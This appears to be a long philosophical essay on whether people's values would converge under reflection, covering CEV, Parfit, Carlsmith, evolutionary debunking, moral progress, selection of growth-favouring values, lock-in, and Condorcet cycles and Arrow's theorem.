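In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, is consistent, has no emotions or interests that favour particular people, and is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt objected that two observers could meet all these conditions and still react differently. Normal human beings differ, and Firth's conditions do not remove every difference that might affect their reactions.

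In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith thought that we have a reason to do something if our fully rational selves would want us to do it. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false beliefs, and desires that are as coherent as possible. Smith also thought that when people argue about reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If that assumption is false, nobody has reasons of the kind that moral claims refer to, and the error theorist is right. Smith was hopeful because argument has already brought many people to agree about questions such as slavery, but he accepted that convergence might fail.

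Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. It starts from the values of everyone alive, idealises them, and gives the AI's programmers no more say than anyone else.

| Clause | What it does to Fred's wishes |
|---|---|
| Knew more | He asks for the box that holds the diamond |
| Thought faster | He prefers the simple plan that he would have found after another week's thought |
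| Were more the people we wished we were | He hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also wants to be free of hatred, so the wish to kill goes |
| Had grown up farther together | His wishes develop through contact with other people, not alone in a padded cell |

Yudkowsky does not assume that people's extrapolated wishes will agree. He uses "spread" for cases where we cannot predict what a person would end up wanting, "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong opposition. So a firm and clear preference of 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled preference of 60%.

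Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing about one particular future. In Yudkowsky's example, our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI leaves their options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it calls a programmer or shuts down safely.

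These rules make CEV a less complete standard of value than it may seem. If half of humanity would end up wanting T and half would want C, the AI could not act on either wish, but it could still prevent futures that nearly everyone would hate. The share formula needs a best feasible future, and we can't get one from a list of futures to avoid.

Yudkowsky revised the rules within two days of writing them. He worried that if the AI had to compromise from the start, people might never agree on how to stop compromising. So he no longer thought the first version had to contain the rules. It was meant to find out what process humanity would prefer and, if necessary, replace itself with that process. He left open whether different first versions would lead to the same final one.

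### Reasons to expect agreement

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same concepts, understood and reflected on the arguments, and were free from distorting influences. He thought that if people would still disagree deeply in these conditions, it would be hard to believe that we can recognise moral truths.

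Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kant's ethics, and contractualism support the same principles. Contractualism here is the view that acts are wrong if they break principles nobody could reasonably reject. He compared defenders of these rival theories to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. He also looked for people who seemed to disagree with him most deeply, such as Nietzsche, who sometimes wrote as if suffering were good. Parfit concluded that Nietzsche's disagreement did not refute the claim, partly because Nietzsche had not been thinking in ideal conditions.

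Counting anyone who still disagrees as the victim of a distorting influence is risky, because the claim then can't be false and so predicts nothing. "Similar" beliefs also may not be similar enough, since people could accept the same principles about promises, killing and charity and still rank C and T in opposite orders.

Shared human psychology gives a more modest reason for optimism. All humans have similar bodies and brains, and people in very different societies praise loyalty, fairness and courage. Human values might therefore converge even if alien values would not converge with them.

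Bensinger predicted that extrapolating his values alone would lead to the same answers as extrapolating everyone's, because his idealised self would want to include everyone else and could choose to extrapolate their values too. He also thinks the universe has so many resources that his selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving the rest for the welfare of other minds.

Deferring to others can bring people's values much closer together, but the deference has to be nearly complete for them to share a strong utopia. The two people who weighed freedom and happiness nine to one in opposite directions each thought the other's favourite future was about 30% as good as their own. Suppose a fraction d of each person's final weights comes from the average of both people's final weights, and the rest comes from their own original weights. The gap between their weights then shrinks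 to 1 − d of its original size. When d is 90%, each person thinks the other's favourite is about 90% as good as their own, which is still too low for a strong utopia. They share one only when d reaches just over 95%.

If d is 100%, the two people agree completely, but nothing determines what they agree on. They are like two diners who each order whatever the other is having. To determine what they agree on, somebody must have wishes that are not about other people's wishes.

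Bensinger's claim could be true of him without being true of everyone. Someone who thinks that unbelievers are in error does not want to average their values with his own, so extrapolating only that person's brain could produce a very different result. Even once everyone has all they want for themselves, people still have to decide which minds to create with the remaining galaxies, and the total hedonist and the holder of the bounded view disagree about that.

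### How much human differences matter

Arguments that value is fragile usually concern machines whose goals differ slightly from ours. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the same arguments would not apply between humans. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to have a mess of conflicting drives, and their final goals to depend on the details of how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which correct them, but that goals are not corrected in the same way. Both descriptions seem to fit humans too.

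Humans differ from one another less than they differ from machines, but nobody has shown that the differences are small enough for reflection to bring their values together. Carlsmith describes reliable convergence among most people as a "convenient" empirical hypothesis that so far has no defence. He also points out that many people mostly want good things for themselves and their families. Two complete egoists could agree on every fact and follow the same reasoning, and each would still care only about their own good.

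If small differences in values ruin a future, you would have to distrust your own future self as well as other people, because reading a book or falling in love may change your values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would use enormous power far better than a machine that only wanted paperclips, and he is wary of judging people by what they would do as dictators of the universe. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has some reason to think that value is less fragile than the argument assumes or that people are more alike, but no way to tell which from the absurdity alone.

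### The same arguments in a different order

Nora and Paul agree about every non-moral fact and start with the same two moral judgements. They think that no number of lives barely worth living is better than a large population of flourishing people. They also think that a change always makes the world better if it adds people with lives worth living while everyone already there gains, or if it raises both total wellbeing and equality among the same people. Parfit's sequence from population A to A+ to Z shows that these judgements conflict if "better than" is transitive, and neither Nora nor Paul will give up transitivity.

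Each judgement starts with a strength of 5. A vivid description of life in Z adds 2 to the first judgement, and a careful defence of the steps from A to Z adds 2 to the second. After each argument, Nora and Paul keep the stronger judgement and halve the strength of the weaker one, which now looks to them like an illusion. Nora hears the description of Z first, and Paul hears the defence of the steps first.

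| Stage | Nora: first judgement | Nora: second judgement | Paul: first judgement | Paul: second judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After one argument | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| After both arguments | 7 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 7 |

Neither Nora nor Paul changes sides after the second argument. If hearing an argument again adds nothing, their values are now stable but still different, although both know the same facts and arguments and follow the same rule. Nora ranks C above the version of T whose minds are barely contented, but Paul will rank that version far above C if he goes on to adopt the total view.

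If they had waited to hear both arguments before revising anything, both judgements would have reached 7, whatever the order. But they would have had no answer while they waited, and if there is always another argument to consider, they can't wait to hear them all. A realist can say that at least one of them discarded good evidence too early, but an anti-realist needs another reason to call the halving rule a mistake, since on that view there is no independent truth it could lead them away from.

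### Whether full information settles what a person values

The case of Nora and Paul assumes that a person can take in all the relevant information. David Sobel doubted this in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives fully, your ideal self would need to know what each is like from the inside. But life in a sheltered religious community may feel the way it does partly because you don't know about the alternatives. If your ideal self lives the lives one after another, her memories of the first will affect her experience of the second. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, the shock might distort her judgement.

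Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone who had absorbed all this information might be so unlike you that her preferences would have no authority over you. Sobel and Rosati were writing about what makes one person's life go well. The difficulty is greater for whole futures, which may contain kinds of minds that no human has had.

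In an earlier essay on idealised values, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that reflect light in complicated patterns. It can't explain why, except that the patterns are a little like happiness, and it says they are probably not conscious. The present Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but his idealised self considers that a terrible mistake. It is hard to say whether the idealised self has discovered what Carlsmith really values or has become alien to him.

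David Enoch asked in 2005 why anti-realists should idealise at all. We put fresh batteries in a watch because we want it to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would not have that reason to change the batteries. Similarly, if our attitudes make things valuable, it is unclear why the attitudes we already have need improving. Sobel replied in 2009 that a person can want something because they misunderstand what it would be like, and that information helps them respond to the thing itself. This explains why we should tell Fred about the diamond, but not how Nora and Paul should choose between two judgements when they already understand both.

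Someone also has to choose the procedure for resolving such conflicts, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of doing it. The facts alone do not determine how much weight to give simplicity or first intuitions. A person's present attitudes may conflict on this too, and using them to choose the procedure rules out the possibility that they are mistaken about it. If we ask the idealised person to choose, almost any procedure could win approval, since brainwashing can leave its victims grateful for it. There is also no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of Carlsmith should think for a thousand years, it is unclear why a hundred copies should not think for a million.

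Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend the universe's resources on eating bricks, so the possible versions can agree that some futures are bad even if they disagree about the best one. Beyond that, he thinks a person has to decide what to value and cannot just discover it. He also thinks a person's idealised values can have gaps, like the view that could not weigh art exactly against contemplation, but that some futures could still be strong utopias.

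### Whether people would reflect and act on the result

In the forum post *Morality is Scary* (2021), Wei Dai suspects that few people besides moral philosophers are unsure of their values and want to improve them through reasoning. Many people who write about AI assume that this attitude is common. Dai thinks that much of morality comes from competition for status, in which people adopt and enforce the rules that earn respect in their group. If members of a group gain respect by being stricter than each other, more time and intelligence might make them stricter still. CEV's clause about growing up together was meant to capture the social forces that make people nicer, but social forces can also make people cruel. To exclude the harmful forces, an AI would already need a standard for telling them from the good ones.

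Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, discusses whether the people who hold power in the future would agree about values, be right about them, and act accordingly. It calls this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Parfit's claim could be true even if such convergence never happened, because it concerns what people would believe in ideal conditions, not whether they would reach those conditions or care about the result.

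The relevant motivation is a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor and believes this is best may not have that desire. She has it only if she would change course after learning that something else was better. If nearly everyone had this desire, even a global dictator might produce a mostly-great future, because he would find out what was good and then pursue it.

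Present agreement is weak evidence for this kind of convergence, partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal and partly because people have reasons to conform. Another commenter on *CEV* observed that social life makes people's behaviour converge but not necessarily their values. Their values do sometimes seem to follow later. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. But pressure can produce agreement on a falsehood as easily as on a truth.

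People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. They must still be close together after ten metres, but that is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. Two who walk in straight lines five degrees apart will be separated by less than a metre after ten metres and by almost nine miles after a hundred miles. The comparison works only if nothing pulls the walkers towards the same destination, and realists and Parfit think the reasons for moral beliefs would pull people towards the same views.

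Past moral change may be only weak evidence of such a pull. Over the last few centuries, people in much of the world have turned against slavery and come to support democracy and equal rights for women. But we grew up with the values that spread, so we would probably call the change progress whether or not it was. Forethought suggests several explanations for the change that give no reason to expect further progress. Liberal values might not have spread so widely if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. They may suit economies that depend on educated workers, and so lose their advantage once machines do the work. Countries may also have become more alike because this makes trade easier and war less likely.

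Whether there has been steady progress also depends on whose values we judge it by. A total utilitarian may regret that families have become smaller, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many past improvements came about because the victims organised and protested, but chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist or digital minds designed to enjoy servitude.

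Advanced AI could help people reflect far more than they do now. It might correct factual mistakes and errors of logic, and simulate what each person would think after millions of years of reflection from many different starting points. This gives reason for optimism about disagreements that rest on such errors. But people might ask for advice only within limits, as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. They might also ignore the conclusions. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after endless ethical reflection, they would conclude that they should spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

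Wealth could help too. Once people can satisfy their selfish desires many times over, even a weak wish to do good might determine how they use most of their resources. There is little evidence of this among billionaires so far. Forethought estimates that their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, while they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as a wish for ever more copies of oneself or for more galaxies than a rival owns. And people who run out of selfish uses for their money may spend the rest on a mistaken ideology.

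### How realism changes the argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because there would then be a moral truth for everyone to find. Even then, they do not expect convergence to be both widespread and motivating. Forethought argues that the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange. Internalists think anyone who believes an act is wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people who suspect that the truth would require sacrifices may avoid learning it. Externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong without caring at all, in which case everyone could learn the truth and behave as before.

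This part of the argument depends on a guess about what the moral truth is like. If it resembles common-sense morality, people will have less reason to avoid it and may already want much of what it recommends. Parfit would have expected fully rational people to respond to the moral truth, but the people who will hold power may not be fully rational or want to become so.

If realism is false, it is harder to say what "accurate" convergence means. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it, so convergence is accurate by your standards only if other people come to share your present preferences. This can't happen for everyone at once. A more careful subjectivist appeals to idealised preferences, but then convergence is accurate by everyone's standards only if different people's ways of idealising produce the same preferences. A single correct way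 to idealise that everyone had to follow would be the kind of objective standard that subjectivists distrust.

Without such a standard, people have many questions to settle, and little would lead them to the same answers. Even two classical utilitarians need to agree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences are best. People with other views also have to agree on which goods matter besides pleasure, how to trade them off, and whether value has a ceiling. If two people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they have about an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten. A 95% chance on each question would raise that to about 60%.

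The questions are probably not independent, since people who share a temperament or a method may agree on several of them at once. How many answers need to match depends on how fussy the views are. For example, two people who both score a common-sense utopia at 95% or more share a strong utopia even if they never agree about what pleasure is.

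## How selection shapes the judges and the values that last

A group can reach agreement without anyone reflecting if those who disagree leave the discussion or never join it. This is a selection effect, a process that determines which people, values or arguments we observe and makes them unrepresentative. Selection may have influenced who writes about the far future and which values humans hold today. It may also determine the values of whoever controls most of the resources later on.

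### Who writes about the far future

Many of the people who try to estimate the value of the far future belong to, or are close to, effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Rethink Charity (2019) analysed 2,513 responses to a survey of effective altruists and found that 80.7% identified with consequentialism, compared with about 31% of the philosophers in PhilPeople's *Survey Results* who accepted or leaned towards it. The effective altruists surveyed were also 71% male, 87% white and 86% non-religious, with a median age of 28.

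These figures are rough because the survey mainly reached people who follow the movement's media, and nobody has a representative list of effective altruists to sample from. *EA Survey 2017 Series Community Demographics* (2017) reports that in 2015, 56% of respondents chose utilitarianism and 13% another form of consequentialism, while 22% had no opinion or did not know the terms. About nine in ten of the rest were consequentialists. Some people in the movement suspect that many respondents picked consequentialism only because they had heard of it.

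Effective altruists may also differ from philosophers about metaethics. *Informal poll on moral realism among EAs at EAG Bay Area* found that anti-realists outnumbered realists by roughly two to one among about 50 people at a conference, whereas realists outnumber anti-realists by more than two to one among philosophers. The poll is weak evidence because it was tiny and the two friends who ran it explained "moral realist" to anyone who did not know the term.

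*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. Both groups of altruists were more impartial than the public and had a wider circle of moral concern. But effective altruists were much more willing than the public to harm a few people to benefit many, although the movement's founding texts reject this. Their average score on this measure was 0.96 standard deviations above the public's, which would put the typical effective altruist above about 83% of the public if scores follow a normal distribution. The organ donors scored slightly below the public.

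One of the questionnaires measured how much moral weight people give to the seven kinds of cooperation that Curry and colleagues found people praising all over the world. Effective altruists gave less weight than the public did to all of these except loyalty to one's group. They also expressed less concern for friends and family. The organ donors were close to the public on most of these values, so the unusual views of effective altruists do not seem to follow simply from caring about strangers.

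A movement like this could attract people who already agree. A utilitarian has a reason to join a group that tries to do the most good, while someone whose ethics is mainly about duties or virtues may not. Suppose that 30% of a population are consequentialists, and that they are nine times as likely to join as other people. About 80% of the members will then be consequentialists, even if nobody has changed their mind. If a member shows an essay to three other members chosen at random, all three will be consequentialists about half the time, compared with under 3% of the time for three people chosen from the whole population. The writer could easily mistake the agreement of three like-minded readers for independent confirmation. Joining may also change people's views, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate that effect from selection.

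Estimators' views about value can reverse a practical conclusion. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, and that the future would then have 10% of the value of the best feasible one. He calls these numbers close to his own views. Making survival certain would gain 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. Someone with an easygoing view of value could agree with him about everything that is likely to happen, yet expect a surviving future to score 90%. For that person, certain survival would gain 18% and perfecting the future only 8%, so survival would take priority.

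A reader of a forum post about long-term scenarios complained that its utopias were very far from anything most people would see as morally valuable. The reader worried that people in the movement dismissed such reactions as attachment to the familiar without trying to understand them. The post's author offered to answer specific objections, but the reader had hoped someone had already collected them.

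Some common features of these utopias are unpopular even with philosophers. In many scenarios, for example, people live as computer programs. In PhilPeople's results, 54% of those who answered thought that replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation would kill the person, and 27% thought the person would survive. If the majority is right, moving everyone into computers would be a catastrophe for the people who moved, however happy the resulting minds were.

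One reply is that unusual judges may have thought harder. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum discussion of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, asked whether philosophers should move their views towards the public's, but was reluctant because the average person's answers looked inconsistent and sometimes implausible. For instance, participants seemed to think adding unhappy people could improve a world if it raised average happiness.

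This is a good reason not to settle population ethics by a vote, but it doesn't show that effective altruists are better judges. Philosophers have also spent years on these questions, and most of them are not consequentialists. If hard thinking led people to consequentialism, we would expect more philosophers to hold it, unless some other kind of selection kept their numbers down. Researchers could instead follow people who start with different views, give them the same arguments and time, and record who changes their mind. That would be more informative than a survey of people who have already joined a movement.

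### Natural selection and the values we already have

Even a perfectly representative group of humans would share values that natural selection influenced. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that this influence is a serious problem for moral realists. She lists six judgements that people in very different cultures accept, including that we have reason to stay alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. Creatures inclined to act this way would have left more descendants than creatures inclined to do the opposite.

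On Street's account, our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that some things called for a response, rather than moral beliefs. A bird may feel such a pull to feed its chicks, and chimpanzees seem to feel one to help others who have groomed them or shared food. Language and reflection came later, and people used them to build moral judgements on these tendencies. Whether someone believes that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends on culture and upbringing.

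A realist therefore has to explain how natural selection relates to moral truths that do not depend on our attitudes. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our values in directions unrelated to the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if many of those values were right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

The alternative is that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because a simpler explanation works without moral truths. Parents who felt they should feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not there was any truth about what parents should do.

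Anti-realists avoid the dilemma because on their view evolution helped create the standard, rather than leading us to one that already existed. Street counts a view as anti-realist even if it says that values depend on what a person would approve of after careful reflection. But anti-realists must accept that a different evolutionary history would have given us a different standard. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had grown up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The best feasible future for such a species might look terrible to us.

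Several realists have replied to Street. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution has led us to a true belief, though for reasons unconnected with its truth. If it is false, many of our values rest on a mistake, and a realist should accept that we know very little about morality. Skarsaune argues that evolution gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case.

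This shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but we still have to decide whether to trust the original claim. Most people are confident enough that pain is bad to trust it. They have much less reason for confidence about whether Future T's 10²⁰ simple, blissful minds are better than Future C's hundred billion flourishing people. No ancestor faced that choice, and our reactions to it probably come from tendencies that evolved for families and small groups.

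Some utilitarians think the evolutionary argument supports their view. In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that natural selection explains why we favour our relatives, but less easily explains the belief that everyone's good matters equally. If so, we should trust the impartial belief more. That would favour effective altruists over the public on the values where Law and colleagues found them unusual. But an impartial view also needs an account of what is good for people, and the belief that pleasure is good and pain bad is an obvious product of natural selection. A utilitarian who rejects the special claims of family because evolution explains them needs a separate reason to keep hedonism.

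### Moral progress as evidence of moral truth

History might provide better evidence that we can discover moral truths. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that values have become more liberal over the centuries because liberal values are objectively correct. He defines liberalism broadly, as treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion.

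His evidence covers many kinds of behaviour. In small-scale societies without states, violence may have caused 10% to 30% of all deaths. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1804 the vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks, and a duel between politicians would be unthinkable now. By modern standards no country was a democracy in 1800, and slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal everywhere. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes Huemer's claim that it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

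Huemer thinks that the usual anti-realist explanations of morality, which appeal to emotions, culture and genes, cannot account for this. Human genes have changed far too little since 1800 to explain the abolition of slavery. Culture explains why neighbours share values, but not why so many cultures changed in the same direction. He thinks people slowly discover moral truths through intuition and reasoning, much as they discover mathematical ones. He does not think this is easy or that most moral beliefs amount to knowledge.

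The rival explanation is that liberal values spread through conquest, wealth and imitation. In the nineteenth century Britain captured slave ships and pressed other countries into treaties against the slave trade. After 1945 the Allies oversaw new constitutions in Japan and West Germany. Hanson has argued that farming societies needed strict rules about obedience, work and sex, and that people relax these rules as they grow rich. Other countries may then copy the rich and powerful ones.

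Imitation especially affects how we should count the evidence. Huemer gives the dates on which 49 countries abolished slavery. Their agreement would be impressive if each had separately concluded that slavery was wrong, but if most copied a few others or gave in to pressure, there were far fewer than 49 independent decisions.

People also judge the past by the values that prevailed. Suppose a culture's views on thousands of questions drift at random, with no tendency in any direction. The typical distance between its past and present values will then grow with the square root of time, so its values of 400 years ago will be about twice as far from today's as those of 100 years ago. Anyone who treats today's values as correct will see centuries of steady improvement, and so will descendants who treat their own, different values as correct.

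But random drift does not explain everything in Huemer's evidence. If values drifted at random, the direction of change in one century would not help predict the direction in the next. Yet campaigns for abolition, women's suffrage and racial equality all applied a similar idea to more people, so something seems to have kept pushing values the same way. It could have been moral insight or rising wealth, trade and literacy, which also lasted for centuries.

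Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that anti-realism explains the historical record better than Huemer's realism does. Both sides have trouble explaining the recent divergence between countries that Jackson and Medvedev found. If everyone were discovering the same truth, we would expect countries to move closer together. If wealth were the whole explanation, we would expect it to make people more liberal outside the West too.

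Even if Huemer is right, his argument settles little about the best feasible future. T's minds are equal and uncoerced, and so are the people in C, so a person can accept everything Huemer calls liberalism and still rank those futures in either order.

### Values that favour growth

Whatever the truth about morality, the future will depend on the values of whoever controls its resources. Suppose one group starts with 1% of all resources and increases its holdings by 3% a year, because its members save nearly everything to expand. Another starts with 99% but increases its holdings by only 2% a year, because its members spend more on art, leisure and their families. The smaller group catches up when (1.03/1.02)ᵗ = 99, after about 471 years.

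| Years of growth | Share of resources held by the faster group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 200 | 7% |
| 471 | 50% |
| 942 | 99% |

This can happen without anyone persuading or attacking anyone else. The faster group's success is not evidence about whether its values are good, since the calculation uses only the growth rates. The calculation also assumes that growth can continue for a very long time. Total resources would be about 22,000 times larger after 471 years and more than 12 billion times larger after 942. On a single planet, growth would probably stop much sooner.

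Expansion into space would make room for much more growth, and Hanson described the competition it might bring in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumed that nothing can travel faster than light, so people far behind the frontier could not catch or stop the colonists ahead of them. The colonists at the frontier would be the descendants of those who moved on fastest, whatever most people had wanted when the expansion began. Colonists who stopped to enjoy a new star system or conserve its resources would fall behind those who used the resources to launch more ships.

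Small differences in behaviour can have large effects in such a race. Suppose settled stars are ten light years apart and ships travel at 90% of the speed of light. One group waits 10 years at each star before sending out more ships, and another waits 100 years. Including travel time, each step takes the first group about 21 years and the second about 111, so the first group's frontier moves over five times as fast. If both groups can spread freely in every direction, the first will eventually have reached about 146 times as much space as the second.

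Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers what this kind of competition might eliminate. Humans value many activities that may not help us compete, such as making music, telling jokes and playing. These activities might have evolved partly because they impressed mates and allies. If future minds could show their abilities with less effort, for example by letting others inspect their code, minds that did none of these things might outcompete those that did. Bostrom imagined an economy of efficient programs in which nobody was conscious. Such a civilisation could be enormously productive, but the total hedonist would consider it worthless because nobody in it would feel anything.

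Jim Buhler's grabby-values selection thesis (2023) applies this reasoning to the values of civilisations that spread through space. "Grabby" civilisations expand quickly and visibly change the regions they take over. Buhler expects values that encourage such expansion to be overrepresented among those that end up controlling space. This selection could happen between groups within a civilisation or between civilisations.

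This seems to favour the total views. A total hedonist sees every unused galaxy as wasted, and so has a strong reason to expand. Someone with the bounded view already gets 99% of the possible value from C's hundred billion people, who need only a tiny part of the universe, and so has little reason to expand further. If both act on their values, the far future will contain many people who agree with the total hedonist. Their agreement would be another selection effect, since people satisfied with less would not have spread.

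Losing the race would be worse on some views than on others. Even 1% of the 20 billion galaxies within reach would be more than enough for C. Someone who holds the bounded view could still live to see a strong utopia if the view's ceiling applies only to what humanity adds and the other galaxies contain nothing that counts as bad. A total hedonist left with the same 1% would lose almost everything unless the winners wanted something similar.

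### Whether competition will keep choosing values

A group's values might also have little effect on how well it competes. If the slower group in our example understands the calculation, it can save and expand as fast as the other group now and use its resources for art and leisure later. Both groups would then grow by 3% a year, and the larger one would keep its 99% indefinitely. Carl Shulman argued along these lines in 2012 that filling the universe with happiness would take only slightly more resources than spreading through it. Almost any goal that needs resources gives people a reason to expand, so selection for expansion need not favour one goal over another.

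But to carry out this plan, the slower group has to make sure that the people or machines who eventually control the resources still want what it wants. Groups that would be happy with any powerful successor do not have to check. If checking reduces a group's growth from 3% to 2%, the growth rates are the same as in the original example, and the less careful group overtakes it after about 471 years. A group might also hesitate to send out colonies for fear that they will rebel. Similarly, some religious communities keep out new ideas to protect their faith, which can leave them with less knowledge and influence.

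A careless group can lose its values if its successors abandon them. Suppose a careless group's holdings grow by 3% a year, but 1.5% of them pass each year to successors with other values. The holdings that still serve the group's original goals grow by only about 1.5% a year, while those of a careful group grow by 2%. Competition may therefore favour an intermediate amount of care, and values could keep changing slowly for a very long time.

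Small changes in values can add up even if everyone approves of each one. If each generation thinks the future its children want is 99% as good as its own ideal, and these losses multiply, then after 100 generations the first generation would consider the result only 37% as good as its ideal. Technologies that could alter people's desires directly might shorten this process from millennia to decades, especially if earlier changes had already altered the desires of the people choosing the next ones.

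A sufficiently powerful group might be able to stop both competition and drift. Its values would then be locked in, meaning they would keep shaping the world for an extremely long time, no matter how strongly future people wanted to change them. Lock-in is an extreme case of path-dependence, in which a society's eventual state depends on which of several possible paths it took earlier.

MacAskill thinks that persistent path-dependence is likely to arise soon, partly because people will gain more control over the future. At present, rulers die, their successors may disagree with them, and later officials can reinterpret any law, however precisely it is written. But digital minds might not age, and an AI system could keep enforcing a constitution as its founders understood it. Parents or governments might also design future people to share their values.

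There may also be less disruption. New technologies have often upset the balance of power, but this would happen less if people had already discovered nearly everything useful. A world government with no rivals would face no threat of conquest. MacAskill also describes a "lock-in escape velocity", which a regime reaches when it holds power long enough to acquire even more lasting ways of keeping it.

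The timing of lock-in would matter a lot. In the growth example, the faster group would have 7% of all resources if shares became fixed after 200 years, and 99% if they became fixed after 942 years. Early lock-in would protect values that tend to lose out in competition, such as a love of leisure, but it would also preserve the mistakes of the time. If Huemer is right about moral progress, this could do great harm, since a society that had locked in its values in 1700 might still have slavery.

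A single government might not end all competition. Parts of it could still compete for influence, and it might struggle to govern colonies so far away that its orders took thousands of years to arrive. Bostrom thought a world order with one ultimate decision-maker, which he called a "singleton", might be the only way to control evolution in the long run. But he did not assume that one would appear, or that its goals would be good if it did.

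The past can have lasting effects even while competition continues, because most of what a group has to adapt to is the behaviour of other groups. Drivers keep to the left in Britain and to the right in France, and in either country it is dangerous to drive on the other side. Organisms have competed for billions of years, yet almost all of them still use nearly the same genetic code, probably because any large change to it would be fatal. Some of our values could survive similarly if enough institutions came to depend on them, although we cannot easily predict which.

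## Combining different values into one ranking

If neither reflection nor competition gives everyone the same values, people could still try to combine their values into a single ranking of futures. "The future's potential value" could then refer to that ranking, just as an election can have a result even though voters disagree.

The obvious way to combine different values into one ranking is by majority vote. Suppose humanity consists of three equally large groups, and only three futures are feasible: C (a hundred billion flourishing people), T (10²⁰ simple, blissful minds) and W (10¹⁵ people, 1% of them miserable). The first group are total hedonists. The second hold the bounded view that ignores misery. The third also hold a bounded view, but they apply the formula to misery separately and give it double weight, so they think W is worse than extinction.

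| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hedonists | T | W | C |
| Bounded, ignoring misery | W | C | T |
| Bounded, with misery counted double | C | T | W |

Two groups out of three prefer T to W, two prefer W to C, and two prefer C to T. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so every future loses to one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785. Voting in rounds would produce a winner, but whoever set the order of the rounds could choose which future won. If people vote on T and W first, T wins that round and then loses to C, but if they vote on W and C first, W wins that round and then loses to T.

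### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. He wanted a method that combines everyone's rankings into one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for it.

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The method works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
2. **Social ordering.** It always produces a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
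3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone ranks one future above another, so does the combined ranking.
4. **Nondictatorship.** Nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case, whatever other people want.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the combined ranking orders two futures depends only on how people rank those two.

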